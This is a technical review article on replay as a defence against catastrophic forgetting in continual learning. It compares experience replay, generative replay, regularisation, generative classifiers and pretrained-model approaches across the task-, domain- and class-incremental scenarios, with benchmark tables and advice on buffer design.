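# Replay as a defence against catastrophic forgetting, and its limits

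## Forgetting, the three learning scenarios and the idea of replay

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of a neural network's earlier abilities when it trains on new data. An image classifier that has learned ten kinds of animal, and then trains only on pictures of vehicles, will typically lose most of its skill with animals quickly. Replay means training on new data together with data that represent the old material. Both topics belong to continual learning, the study of how to train one model on data that arrive in sequence and change over time. Researchers call each block of data with its own distribution a task.

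The interest is partly practical, because training a large network takes a lot of computing. It would be convenient to train only on new data as they arrive, but the network would then forget what it had learned from the old data. Companies therefore tend to retrain the whole network from scratch at intervals, using old and new data together, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi note in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024).

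### How new training overwrites old

The psychologists McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated the effect in 1989 with simple arithmetic. They trained a network on the 17 "ones" sums (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got all of them right, then trained it on the 17 corresponding "twos" sums. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that accuracy on the ones fell to 20% within one to five rounds of the new training and to 1% after five more. By round 15 the network answered none of them correctly. People also forget old material when they learn something that competes with it, but more gradually, and this contrast led McCloskey and Cohen to use the word "catastrophic". Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned items in network models of human memory.

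The cause lies in how these networks learn. A network holds everything it has learned in one shared set of weights, θ. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each of which lowers the loss (the measure of error) on the current data:

θ ← θ − η g_new

Here g_new is the gradient of the loss on the new task and η is the step size. The old task appears nowhere in the rule. What a step does to the old loss depends on how the old task's gradient, g_old, lines up with the new one. To a first approximation:

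change in L_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

If the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, training on the new task also improves the old one. If they are more than 90 degrees apart, every step that helps the new task hurts the old one. Just after training on the old task ends, g_old is close to zero, so the first steps do little damage. As the weights move away from the old solution, g_old grows and, while they are still near it, comes to oppose the direction in which they are moving. The update rule does not take g_old into account. Hinton and colleagues wrongly guessed in 1986 that the effects of the many small weight changes on older learning would mostly cancel out.

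A network that forgets an earlier task usually still has enough capacity for both tasks. If the training data alternate between the two, the same network learns both, so weights that serve both tasks must exist. When the network is trained on one task after the other, nothing in the training steers it towards those weights.

Capacity can still be the limit. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained a very small language model (6 million parameters) on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per parameter. This model could not get better at Spanish without getting worse at English, even when the training objective penalised changes to its earlier predictions. A model pretrained on only 20 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English. So the claim that forgetting is not a capacity problem holds for networks with spare capacity,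 but not for a small model trained close to saturation.

### Three scenarios

How severe the forgetting is, and which remedies might work, depends on what the model must infer at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) classifies problems by the mapping the model must learn. Here X denotes the inputs, C the set of tasks and Y the labels within a task.

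- In task-incremental learning the mapping is X × C → Y. The model receives the input together with the identity of its task. Learning the piano and then the violin is like this, since it is always clear which instrument is in one's hands.
- In domain-incremental learning the mapping is X → Y. The model does not receive the task and does not need it, because all tasks share the same outputs. An example is learning to drive in sunshine and later in snow.
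- In class-incremental learning the mapping is X → C × Y. The model must work out both the task and the label within it, which amounts to telling apart every class seen so far. A model that learned cats and dogs first, and cows and horses later, must also be able to tell a cat from a cow.

The standard toy problem, Split MNIST, can be used in all three scenarios. MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Split MNIST divides the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each, which the network learns one at a time. Suppose the pairs are 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on, and the test image shows a 2. The table gives the question the network must answer in each scenario, along with two accuracies that van de Ven and colleagues measured on a network with two hidden layers of 400 units.

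| Scenario | Question for an image of a 2 | Sequential training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Given that this is a 2 or a 3, which is it? | 84.3% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | Is this digit even or odd? | 60.1% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits is this? | 19.9% | 98.2% |

Sequential training, the lower reference point, means training on each task in turn with no protection against forgetting. Joint training, the upper reference point, uses the data of all tasks at once. Both ran for the same total number of steps in this experiment, so extra training does not explain the gap between the columns.

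Simple patterns of forgetting can explain the two lower scores. In the class-incremental version, a network that answered every image with one of the last two digits it had learned, and chose correctly between those two, would score about 20%, almost exactly the measured figure. In the domain-incremental version, perfect accuracy on the last pair and random guessing on the other four would give 60%. The task-incremental score is higher partly because each task has its own output units, which later training leaves unchanged, although it still alters the hidden layers beneath them. The scores in the joint column hardly differ between scenarios, so the network has ample capacity for all ten digits in each.

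Class-incremental learning is difficult even without forgetting, because the network must distinguish classes that never appear in the same training stage. If it learns 0 versus 1 and then 2 versus 3, it must also separate a 1 from a 2, and remembering both distinctions perfectly would not teach it to do so. In task-incremental learning, forgetting is easy to avoid by training a separate small network for each task. The challenge is to improve on this by using what the model learns on one task to help with another.

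The scenario depends on what the model receives at test time, and in all three the model may have task labels during training. The definitions also do not require sharp boundaries between tasks. The data can drift gradually from one task to the next or return to an earlier one, and real problems often mix scenarios.

### Measuring what the network keeps

Let a(k, i) be the accuracy on task i after the network has finished training on task k. With T tasks in all, the usual headline measure is average accuracy, the mean of a(T, i) over all tasks. Forgetting on task i is the drop since the network first learned it:

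forgetting(i) = a(i, i) − a(T, i)

Many papers report backward transfer, which is the same quantity with the sign reversed and averaged over the earlier tasks. A positive value means later training improved performance on the old tasks, which rarely happens.

Neither measure is enough alone. A network that scores 0% on the first of two tasks and 100% on the second has the same average accuracy as one that learned the first perfectly and never learned the second. The second network also shows no forgetting. The accuracy on each task straight after learning it, a(i, i), distinguishes the two.

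An accuracy of zero on old material can also overstate how much a network has forgotten. In early work, Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long networks took to relearn such material, and those that seemed to have forgotten everything often relearned it very quickly. French adds that later studies found cases where the forgetting was more thorough.

Scores also vary from run to run. *Understanding Replay Generalization in Continual Learning*, a 2026 analysis, treats the final weights as a random quantity that depends on the data stream, which old examples were stored, and randomness in the optimiser. The Split MNIST figures above are means over 20 runs, with the digits paired at random each time.

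### Replay as an estimate of the joint loss

Since joint training works, the natural aim is to imitate it without keeping all the data. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, put the idea in one line:

L_joint ≈ L_new + estimate of L_old

The loss on the new data can be computed directly, but the loss on the old data has to be approximated because most or all of those data are gone. Replay approximates it by running the current network on data that represent the earlier tasks. The gradient of this second loss term pulls the network back towards the old solution, which plain gradient descent does not do. In class-incremental learning, replay also puts old and new classes in the same training step, so the network can learn the boundary between them.

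The two terms need weights. If N tasks have arrived so far and all matter equally, the average loss over them is:

L_total = (1/N) L_new + (1 − 1/N) L_replay

Van de Ven and colleagues used this weighting. On the fifth task of Split MNIST, the new data had a weight of 0.2 and the replayed data 0.8. Each training step used 128 new images and 128 replayed ones, so with a balanced store of old examples, each of the eight old digits contributed about 16 images and each of the two new digits about 64. The weights corrected this imbalance, so each digit accounted for a tenth of the total loss. Other researchers add the two losses without weighting them, or multiply the replay loss by a factor they tune.

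Methods differ mainly in where the stand-in data come from. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023) distinguishes three forms:

- Experience replay keeps a limited number of real examples from earlier tasks in a memory buffer and trains on them again.
- Generative replay trains a model of the earlier data and samples artificial examples from it, so that no originals need to stay in storage.
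- Representation replay works with the network's internal activations in place of raw inputs. These too can be stored or generated. Other names for it are latent, feature and internal replay.

In each case the estimate can be poor, because the buffer is small or the generated examples are inaccurate. But Hess and colleagues found that even when the network replays all the old data, its accuracy on old tasks drops for a while at the start of each new task, an effect known as the stability gap.

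Replayed inputs also need targets. The obvious choice is the original label. The alternative is distillation, which trains a model to match the output probabilities of another model, here usually its own earlier copy. For an input x and possible outputs o, the distillation loss is:

L_distil = −Σ_o p_old(o | x) log p_θ(o | x)

The frozen copy supplies p_old and the network in training supplies p_θ. Both networks usually soften their probabilities by dividing the raw scores by a "temperature" above 1, which makes the less likely answers count for more. A label records only that an image is a 3, while the old network's output might also show that it looked somewhat like an 8, which is part of what the network had learned. Distillation is also useful when no labels exist, as with generated images.

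### Where the idea came from

Replay is nearly as old as research on catastrophic forgetting. Around 1990, several researchers, including Ratcliff, tried mixing some old items into the new training set, which they called rehearsal. Every method they tested for choosing the items reduced forgetting. In 1995 Anthony Robins proposed pseudorehearsal for cases where the old items are no longer available. It feeds random inputs through the trained network, records the outputs, and mixes these artificial pairs into the new training set. The pairs approximate the function the network had learned, even though the inputs don't resemble its original training data. This worked less well than rehearsing real examples but far better than no rehearsal, at least on small problems. Pseudorehearsal is a forerunner of both generative replay and distillation.

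Neuroscience was a second influence. Place cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a particular location. Studies published in 1989 and 1994 recorded these cells during sleep and found that their firing rates correlated strongly with those from the animal's recent waking task. In 1995 McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed an explanation now known as complementary learning systems theory. In their account, the hippocampus learns individual experiences quickly and then trains the neocortex, which slowly learns general structure without losing what it had learned before.

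Replay in the brain only loosely resembles a memory buffer. Hayes, Krishnan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Replay in Deep Learning* that the brain replays highly processed representations, not raw sensory input, which makes representation replay the closest of the three forms to biology. The brain's replay is also selective, often partial and not always faithful to experience. In one maze experiment, the activity in rats' brains corresponded to shortcuts the animals had never taken. Flesch and colleagues found that people learned better when tasks came in separate blocks than when they were interleaved, whereas neural networks need interleaving. These differences make the biology weak evidence about which replay methods will work, though it is still a good source of ideas for them.

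### The rival strategies

Four other approaches recur in comparisons with replay.

- Parameter regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.
- Functional regularisation penalises changes to the network's outputs at a chosen set of inputs.
- Task-specific components reserve parts of the network for particular tasks, which requires knowing or inferring the task at test time.
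- Template-based classification learns a separate summary or model of each class and assigns an input to the class that fits it best.

Replay and functional regularisation overlap. If an old copy of the network labels the replayed inputs, the method fits both descriptions, and van de Ven and colleagues class the usual kind of generative replay as functional regularisation "despite its name". In practice, it matters more whether the inputs represent the earlier tasks. Learning without forgetting, a well-known method, applies distillation only to the new task's inputs, so it needs no store or generator, but it depends on old and new inputs being similar enough for the old network to give meaningful outputs.

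## Deciding whether a problem needs replay

Replay requires storage or a generative model, plus extra training on old material at every stage. Whether a problem needs replay depends mainly on the scenario, and then on how good the network's features are before the sequence of tasks begins.

### Identifying the scenario

If each input's task is given at test time, the problem is task-incremental. If it isn't, the problem is class-incremental when a correct answer requires inferring the task, and domain-incremental when it doesn't.

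The supplement to van de Ven and colleagues' 2022 paper gives the example of a model trained first on images of cats and chickens, then on dogs and ducks. Choosing between cat and chicken for an image known to come from the first batch is task-incremental, classifying any image as a mammal or a bird is domain-incremental, and choosing among all four animals is class-incremental. Writing down the exact question the finished model will have to answer therefore helps identify the type of problem.

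Real problems can mix scenarios. Suppose a factory camera has to recognise new products as they arrive, under lighting that changes with the season. The new products make the problem class-incremental, and the changing lighting makes it domain-incremental as well. A remedy for one part may not help with the other.

A component that identifies the task has to learn to tell apart tasks that arrive one after another, which is itself a class-incremental problem. Adding one to turn a class-incremental problem into an easier task-incremental one therefore only moves the difficulty into that component.

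### How the strategies compare

In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias (2019) tested the main strategies in all three scenarios and concluded that replay "seems required" for class-incremental learning. They used only MNIST digits and warned that such images are easy to generate. The 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues added a harder benchmark and methods that classify with templates.

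The harder benchmark, Split CIFAR-100, divides the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes. The dataset contains small colour photographs, with 500 training images per class. As far as possible, every method used the same base network and the same number of training steps. For CIFAR-100, this network had five convolutional layers followed by two trainable layers of 2,000 units. The researchers pretrained the convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with different classes, and froze them.

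The methods used different amounts of memory. Those with a buffer stored 100 images per class, which is about one in 60 of the training images for MNIST and one in five for CIFAR-100. Those with a generative model used up to three times as many parameters as the rest. Comparing a buffer with a generative model is therefore somewhat arbitrary, as the researchers point out.

The table gives final accuracy in per cent, averaged over all tasks. EWC (elastic weight consolidation) is a form of parameter regularisation. LwF (learning without forgetting) needs no store or generator. "Separate networks" divides the parameter budget equally among the tasks. Brain-inspired replay generates internal activations instead of images.

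| Method | MNIST task | MNIST domain | MNIST class | CIFAR task | CIFAR domain | CIFAR class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| Separate networks | 99.6 | – | – | 76.8 | – | – |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| LwF | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 78.6 | 29.5 | 25.6 |
| Plain generative replay | 99.5 | 95.6 | 90.4 | 71.4 | 20.5 | 9.7 |
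| Brain-inspired replay | 99.6 | 97.3 | 94.4 | 79.1 | 30.3 | 25.8 |
| Experience replay | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| Generative classifier | – | – | 93.8 | – | – | 46.8 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

In the task-incremental columns, using a separate network for each task is a fairer baseline than sequential training, which almost every method beats, because separate networks cannot forget. On CIFAR-100, experience replay only matches this baseline (76.4% against 76.8%), and plain generative replay falls five points short. Of the methods in the table, only LwF and brain-inspired replay do better, presumably because sharing one network lets what it learns on some tasks help with others. So there is little need for replay if the model will always be told which task it is doing.

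How the network uses the task's identity also matters. Usually, the network uses it to select a separate output layer for each task. On Permuted MNIST, where each task shows all ten digits with the pixels scrambled in a new fixed order, van de Ven and colleagues instead switched off a different random 60% of the hidden units for each task. This raised accuracy from 79.3% to 90.6% with no other protection against forgetting. With experience replay, accuracy rose less, from 93.6% to 95.5%.

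In the domain-incremental columns replay leads on both benchmarks, but I would not generalise from that.

On the domain-incremental version of permuted MNIST, however, EWC nearly matched generative replay. Van de Ven and Tolias measured 94.3% for EWC, 95.1% for generative replay and 97.6% for joint training. The split benchmarks are also artificial as domain-incremental problems, because each output stands for an arbitrary group of classes (ten unrelated kinds of object, in the case of CIFAR-100). A real change of domain, such as driving in sunshine and then in snow, is not much like this, and a regulariser takes little enough effort to try first.

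The methods differ most in the class-incremental columns. EWC scores about the same as sequential training on both benchmarks. All the replay methods do well on Split MNIST. On CIFAR-100, experience replay scores 12 points below joint training, and brain-inspired replay does no better than LwF. Plain generative replay barely improves on sequential training there, because natural images are too hard for its generator.

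Van de Ven and colleagues conclude that replay is the only strategy among the top performers in all three scenarios. This is true of replay methods as a group, but no single replay method is best in all three. On CIFAR-100, brain-inspired replay is best in the task-incremental scenario and experience replay is best in the domain-incremental one. In the class-incremental scenario, the generative classifier, which uses no replay, beats both by at least nine points.

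Poor tuning does not explain EWC's failure, because the researchers chose its penalty strength by searching on the test data of all tasks, an advantage no real system would have. The replay methods may even be somewhat underrated on CIFAR-100, since early experiments suggested that giving the replay loss less weight would improve several of them there, though it would make results somewhat worse on MNIST.

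Sharp boundaries between tasks do not explain the ranking either. Van de Ven and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with tasks that blended gradually into the next and a first task that returned at the end. Experience replay with 1,000 stored images scored 95.7% in the domain-incremental version and 93.9% in the class-incremental one. Synaptic intelligence, another parameter regulariser, scored 78.4% and 42.7%, close to the 74.8% and 43.1% of sequential training.

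### Why regularisation fails when classes never meet

EWC adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

L_total = L_new + (λ/2) Σ_k Σ_i F_i,k (θ_i − θ*_i,k)²

Here θ*_i,k is the value of weight i at the end of task k, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. F_i,k, an entry of the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the network's output probabilities on task k respond to that weight. The penalty makes weights that mattered for old tasks harder to change and leaves the others free to change. LwF protects outputs instead of weights. While the network learns 2s and 3s, LwF trains it to keep giving those images the same scores for 0 and 1 as its earlier copy did.

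Both methods preserve what the network has learned, but neither trains it to tell a 1 from a 2 if those digits appeared in different tasks.

*Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning* (Khademi Nori and Kim, 2024) makes this precise by treating a classifier with N classes as a collection of two-class classifiers, one for each pair. Split MNIST's five tasks contain one pair of digits each, so training covers only 5 of the 45 possible pairs. In Split CIFAR-100, the tasks cover 450 of 4,950. A perfect regulariser would preserve the pairs that training covered but do nothing for the rest. Khademi Nori and Kim call the resulting errors task confusion rather than forgetting, because the network never learned to distinguish those pairs. Replay covers the missing pairs by mixing old and new classes.

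An earlier paper, *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning* (2019), also proved that a model trained with regularisation alone cannot learn to distinguish classes from different tasks. Supplying the task label at test time removes the problem, which fits EWC's 99.1% in the task-incremental column.

In practice, a network trained on Split MNIST almost always answers with one of the last two digits, rather than guessing at random between the missing pairs. Every training image in the last stage shows one of those two digits, so minimising the loss raises their scores and lowers the other eight, whatever the image.

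Khademi Nori and Kim hypothesise that methods which only prevent forgetting can reach at most 100/T per cent accuracy with T tasks, which is 20% for Split MNIST and 10% for Split CIFAR-100. They mention published exceptions, and LwF clearly exceeds the limit in the table above, with 25.6% on Split CIFAR-100. Their own distillation baseline stayed at 9.8%. The weight on the distillation term may explain some of the difference, since van de Ven and colleagues found that lowering it improved LwF substantially on this benchmark. The limit therefore describes EWC well but does not hold for all regularisation methods.

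The choice of images matters too. FROMP, a functional regulariser, holds the network's outputs steady on 100 stored images per class. It scored 77.4% on class-incremental Split MNIST, against 21.9% for LwF. Keeping the probability of "1" high on a stored image of a 1 also keeps the probability of "2" low, so FROMP supplies part of the missing comparison. But it needs a buffer, as does experience replay, which scored 88.8%.

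### Finding the task and finding the class

Another way to see the problem is to split the probability of a class into two factors. If class y belongs to task t, then for an input x:

P(y | x) = P(t | x) × P(y | x, t)

The two factors are task identification and classification within the task. Task-incremental learning involves only classification, because the model is told which task each input belongs to.

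A network that always predicts a class from the last task of Split MNIST stays at about 20% accuracy because of the first factor, task identification, which it gets right for only one image in five. Perfect memory of the other four tasks would not help, since the network never predicts their classes.

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, turned this into two bounds. They measure the loss on each factor by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct answer. If the loss is at most δ for task identification and at most ε within the task, the class-incremental loss is at most δ + ε. Conversely, if the class-incremental loss is at most η, so is the loss on each factor. A good class-incremental model must therefore be good at both task identification and within-task prediction, whether or not it computes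 them separately.

Task identification can be hard even when a model trains on all the data at once. On CIFAR-100, joint training scores 78.8% when the model is given the task and 49.8% when it is not. That 29-point gap is not caused by forgetting, so no amount of replay should be expected to close it.

Kim and colleagues also show that identifying the task is closely tied to out-of-distribution detection, or recognising inputs unlike those a model trained on. If each task has a detector that reliably rejects the other tasks' inputs, the detectors together identify the task. This suggests that a model could avoid replay by protecting each task's part of the network with masks, training each part as a detector, and combining the scores. *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) takes a similar approach, using detectors that work on an already trained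 network and need no stored examples.

Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, object that an ordinary detector considers only one task at a time. Suppose a feature has mean 0 under both task A and the other tasks, with variance 1 under A and 0.01 under the others. A value of 0 is more typical of A than a value of 1 is, but it probably comes from the other tasks, whose density there is ten times higher. A value of 1 almost certainly comes from A. The detector should therefore use the ratio of the two densities, which requires some record of the other tasks to estimate. Lin and colleagues use a memory buffer for this. They also train each task's model with the buffer's examples as an extra "other" class, so their method includes replay in the sense used here.

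### Templates in place of replay

A classifier can also compare classes at test time, when it has a summary of each one available. The generative classifier, which van de Ven, Li and Tolias (2021), in *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers*, proposed for this purpose, learns a separate model of what each class looks like. It then applies Bayes' rule:

predicted class = the y that maximises p(x | y) p(y)

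An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x) directly, which leads to forgetting when classes arrive in sequence. Training on a stage that contains only 2s and 3s biases it towards labelling every image a 2 or a 3, but does not distort p(x | y), the appearance of a given digit. That appearance can be learned separately for each class, so the class-incremental problem becomes a task-incremental one in which each "task" is to model one class. With a separate model per class, there is no forgetting, and the order in which the classes arrive makes no difference.

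The 2021 experiments used a small variational autoencoder for each class. This network compresses an input into a few random variables and reconstructs the input from them, and it also gives an estimate of p(x | y). The table compares this method with two others on four class-incremental benchmarks: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CORe50. Only the CIFAR-100 and CORe50 runs used pretrained layers, which were frozen. CORe50 consists of video frames of everyday objects, and each frame appeared only once in these experiments.

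| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative classifier | 93.8 | 56.0 | 49.6 | 70.8 |
| SLDA | 87.3 | 38.4 | 44.5 | 70.8 |
| Ordinary classifier trained on samples from the same generative models | 85.9 | 13.7 | 33.8 | 47.9 |
| Joint training | 98.2 | 82.1 | 54.1 | 71.9 |

The third row shows the effect of using the same generative models differently. Van de Ven and colleagues sampled images or features from the generative classifier's models and trained an ordinary classifier on them. This classifier did worse than the generative one on every benchmark, with accuracy on CIFAR-10 falling from 56.0% to 13.7%. A model of cats can be too crude to generate convincing cat pictures and still assign a cat photograph a higher probability than a model of trucks does.

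SLDA (streaming linear discriminant analysis) is much simpler. It keeps a mean feature vector for each class and one shared covariance matrix, and can draw only straight boundaries between classes. On CORe50, with features from a network pretrained on the large ImageNet collection, it matched the generative classifier and came within about a point of joint training.

These results contradict the 2019 suggestion that class-incremental learning requires replay. In the 2022 comparison, the generative classifier reached 46.8% on CIFAR-100, three points below joint training and nine above experience replay with 100 images per class. A larger buffer would narrow the gap with replay. By then van de Ven and colleagues had revised the claim, proposing that a method may have to compare classes from different tasks either during training, as replay does, or during classification, as templates do.

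Templates also have drawbacks. The generative classifier has to evaluate every class for every prediction. At the 10,000 random samples per class used in the 2021 experiments, classifying one CIFAR-100 image takes a million evaluations. Using a single sample per class takes far less computation and still gave 45.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100, but it cut accuracy on CORe50 from 70.8% to 61.0%. The number of models also grows with the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, with no pretrained layers, the generative classifier scored 26 points below joint training.

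Stronger generative models might help with that last problem. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) tried the idea with modern diffusion and autoregressive image models and found promising accuracy without forgetting. The test covered only ten ImageNet classes in two tasks, so it is weak evidence of how the approach would perform on hundreds of classes.

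### Replay-free methods on large pretrained models

Much recent work on class-incremental learning starts from a large pretrained network and leaves most of it frozen. Prompt methods learn a few extra input vectors that steer the network. Adapter methods insert small trainable layers. The simplest methods train nothing inside the network and assign each input to the class whose mean feature vector is nearest.

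Freezing the feature extractor f matters because class means depend on it. The mean for class c is the average of f(x) over that class's training images. If later training changes f, the correct mean shifts, and it can't be recomputed exactly without the old images. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) is one of many attempts to estimate this drift. If f is frozen, the means stay valid no matter how many stages the classes arrive in.

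Methods that store no images can be less accurate on longer task sequences. *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026) tested such methods with the feature extractor trained from scratch. LDC, which corrects class means for drift, ended at 45.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks and 35.5% with twenty.

Replay-free methods that use frozen pretrained encoders are still improving. *TAP* (2026) uses CLIP, a pair of networks that learned to match images with captions. It models the distribution of each class's image features and combines the result with evidence from the class names. Its average accuracy over nine datasets was the highest of the methods compared, both during and at the end of the sequence.

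A high score on such a benchmark partly reflects the pretraining. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) pretrained a vision transformer on ImageNet after removing the 389 of its 1,000 classes that were similar or identical to classes in the test datasets. With this pretraining, DER++, which replays stored images, rose from 46.9% to 66.9%, and PASS, which stores no images, rose from 32.4% to 68.3%. Pretraining therefore eliminated the 14.5-point advantage of the method that replays images. Since the overlapping classes had been removed, the gain must have come from general visual features.

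Most benchmarks do not take this precaution. *Miles* (2026) compares seven methods that store no examples and six that do, all on a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images. It states that none of its six test datasets is part of the pretraining data, which "naturally" avoids leakage. This is roughly right for duplicate images. *A Dataset is Worth 1 MB* (2026) searched ImageNet-21K for copies of images from two of those six datasets, and found none of the 101,000 images in Food-101 and 2 of the 11,788 in CUB-200, a bird dataset.

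A network that learned to separate a thousand kinds of object in pretraining has little left to learn when the same kinds arrive as "new" classes. Two of the six test sets in *Miles*, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, show ImageNet's object classes in difficult photographs and in renditions such as paintings. *Class Incremental Learning with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2023) replaced ImageNet-21K weights with CLIP's in one baseline because the ImageNet-21K classes overlap with those of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, which would bias the results. CLIP's training data may also contain test images. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found that an open version of CLIP scored about 14 points higher on ImageNet test images that had leaked into its pretraining set than on those that had not. Some of that gap may arise because widely copied images are easier, and the test did not involve continual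 learning.

It is unclear how many points class overlap adds to a typical replay-free result. Measuring this would require running the same method on two networks, one pretrained with the overlapping classes and one pretrained without them. *Open-World Continual Learning* compared only a network pretrained without them to one with no pretraining. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *CLDyB*, raise the same concern about contamination and add that the standard benchmarks have become too easy. They instead search for task sequences that are hard for the methods being tested. For a practical decision, the safest evidence is a trial on data the pretrained model is unlikely to have seen.

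In this literature, methods that store no raw examples are usually called "exemplar-free", but they can still use replay. PASS keeps a mean feature vector for each class and trains its classifier on noisy copies of these vectors. *Study of Class-Incremental Radio Frequency Fingerprint Recognition Without Storing Exemplars* (2026) identifies radio transmitters with a pretrained extractor and adapters. It fits a mixture of Gaussians to each class's features, then samples artificial features for old classes while it trains on new ones. Both methods use representation replay, so their success is not evidence that replay is unnecessary.

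Pretraining can also reduce the amount of replay a problem needs without removing the need. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) applied experience replay to robot-control models with different amounts of pretraining. The pretrained models' advantage grew as the replay buffer shrank. With ten stored steps of robot experience, about 0.2% of the data, every model forgot, though the one with the most pretraining forgot least.

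### Choosing between components, templates and replay

The evidence supports a fairly short procedure for classification problems.

1. If the model will know the task at test time, use separate components: an output layer, an adapter or a small network for each task. Add replay or distillation only if a shared network then beats separate networks of the same total size.
2. If the model will not know the task and does not need to, try a regulariser on a realistic sequence of domains. Move to replay if accuracy on the earlier domains drops too far. Templates have no particular advantage here, because the classes stay the same.
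3. If the model must tell apart all classes and a suitable pretrained network exists, freeze it and classify by class means or SLDA. Compare the result with joint training of the whole network on whatever data are available for a trial. If the gap is small, replay has little to add.
4. If the gap is large, or the features must keep changing as new classes arrive, use replay. Experience replay is the natural first choice where storing examples is allowed. Where it is not, consider a generative classifier if slow predictions are acceptable, or replay of generated features.

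## Replaying stored examples

Experience replay adds a memory buffer to ordinary training and changes little else. Each training step has five parts:

1. Draw a batch of new examples from the current task.
2. Draw a batch of stored examples from the buffer, usually at random.
3. Compute the loss on each batch and combine the two losses.
4. Update the weights with one gradient step on the combined loss.
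5. Update the buffer: choose which new examples to store and, once it is full, which old ones to overwrite.

Some versions carry out the fifth part only at the end of each task. Replay adds modestly to training time. In *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019) paired every 10 new examples with 10 stored ones. They ran a task-incremental test on CIFAR-100, split into tasks of five classes, in which each new example appeared only once. Training took 116 seconds, compared with 87 for sequential training. With one stored example per class, accuracy rose from 40.6% to 56.2%.

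### Weighting old and new data

The common weighting, described in the first section, gives the new task 1/N of the loss after N tasks and gives replay the remaining 1 − 1/N. The simplest alternative is the unweighted sum, which *Continual Learning with Strong Experience Replay* (2023) uses. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) instead merges the buffer with the new dataset and draws batches from the mixture, so replay's expected share is the buffer's size divided by the size of the merged set.

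The rules can assign very different shares of the loss. The table shows these shares for the last task of Split CIFAR-100, with 10 new classes of 500 images each, 90 old classes and a buffer of 1,000 images.

| Rule | All replay | Each new class | Each old class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/N and 1 − 1/N | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| Unweighted sum | 50% | 5% | 0.56% |
| Merged dataset | 17% | 8.3% | 0.19% |

The merged dataset mirrors the balance of joint training only if the buffer holds most of the old data. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* describes the merged dataset as having this balance, but the buffer here holds 1,000 of 45,000 old images, so each new class counts 45 times as much as each old one.

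Equal shares are a sensible default but not always the best setting. In van de Ven and colleagues' comparison, a lower replay weight seemed to suit CIFAR-100, perhaps because it made the network less likely to memorise a few repeated images.

### Choosing what to store

Reservoir sampling keeps a uniform random sample of a stream without knowing the stream's length in advance. If the buffer holds 1,000 examples, the first 1,000 all enter. After that, the n-th example enters with probability 1,000/n, so the 10,000th has a 10% chance. Each new entry overwrites a stored example chosen at random.

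Later examples are less likely to enter the 1,000-example buffer, but they also have less time to be overwritten. The n-th example replaces any given stored example with probability (1,000/n) × (1/1,000) = 1/n. An example in the buffer after step m is therefore still there after step n with probability m/n. The 5,000th example enters with probability 20% and then survives to step 10,000 with probability 50%, so its overall chance of being in the buffer at that point is 10%. Each of the first 10,000 examples has the same chance.

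Reservoir sampling needs neither labels nor task boundaries, but its buffer copies the proportions of the stream, with random variation, so some classes can be left out. One of Chaudhry and colleagues' tests had 85 classes and 85 slots. A random sample of that size would leave about 31 classes with no stored example. Reservoir sampling scored 53.1% in that test, against 56.2% for a "ring buffer", which reserves slots for each class and keeps the latest examples. With 13 slots per class, reservoir sampling did better, scoring 68.5% against 64.3%. The ring buffer wastes space early on because the slots for future classes stay empty.

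A class-balanced buffer avoids both problems by dividing all its slots equally among the classes seen so far. A buffer of 1,000 examples holds 100 per class after 10 classes and 10 per class after 100. Chaudhry and colleagues also suggest a hybrid that uses reservoir sampling until some class has only one example left, then switches to per-class quotas.

Favouring some tasks does not seem to help. In *Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods*, Merlin, Lomonaco and colleagues (2022) compared a buffer balanced across tasks with seven unbalanced ones on Split MNIST. With 100 stored images, the balanced buffer scored 82.4% and the others between 72.8% and 81.0%. However, the imbalance was severe. In the simplest schemes, each task had three times as many slots as the next most favoured, so during the fifth task the least favoured old task kept only two or three images.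 With 5,000 stored images, the best unbalanced buffer came within 0.1 points of the balanced one.

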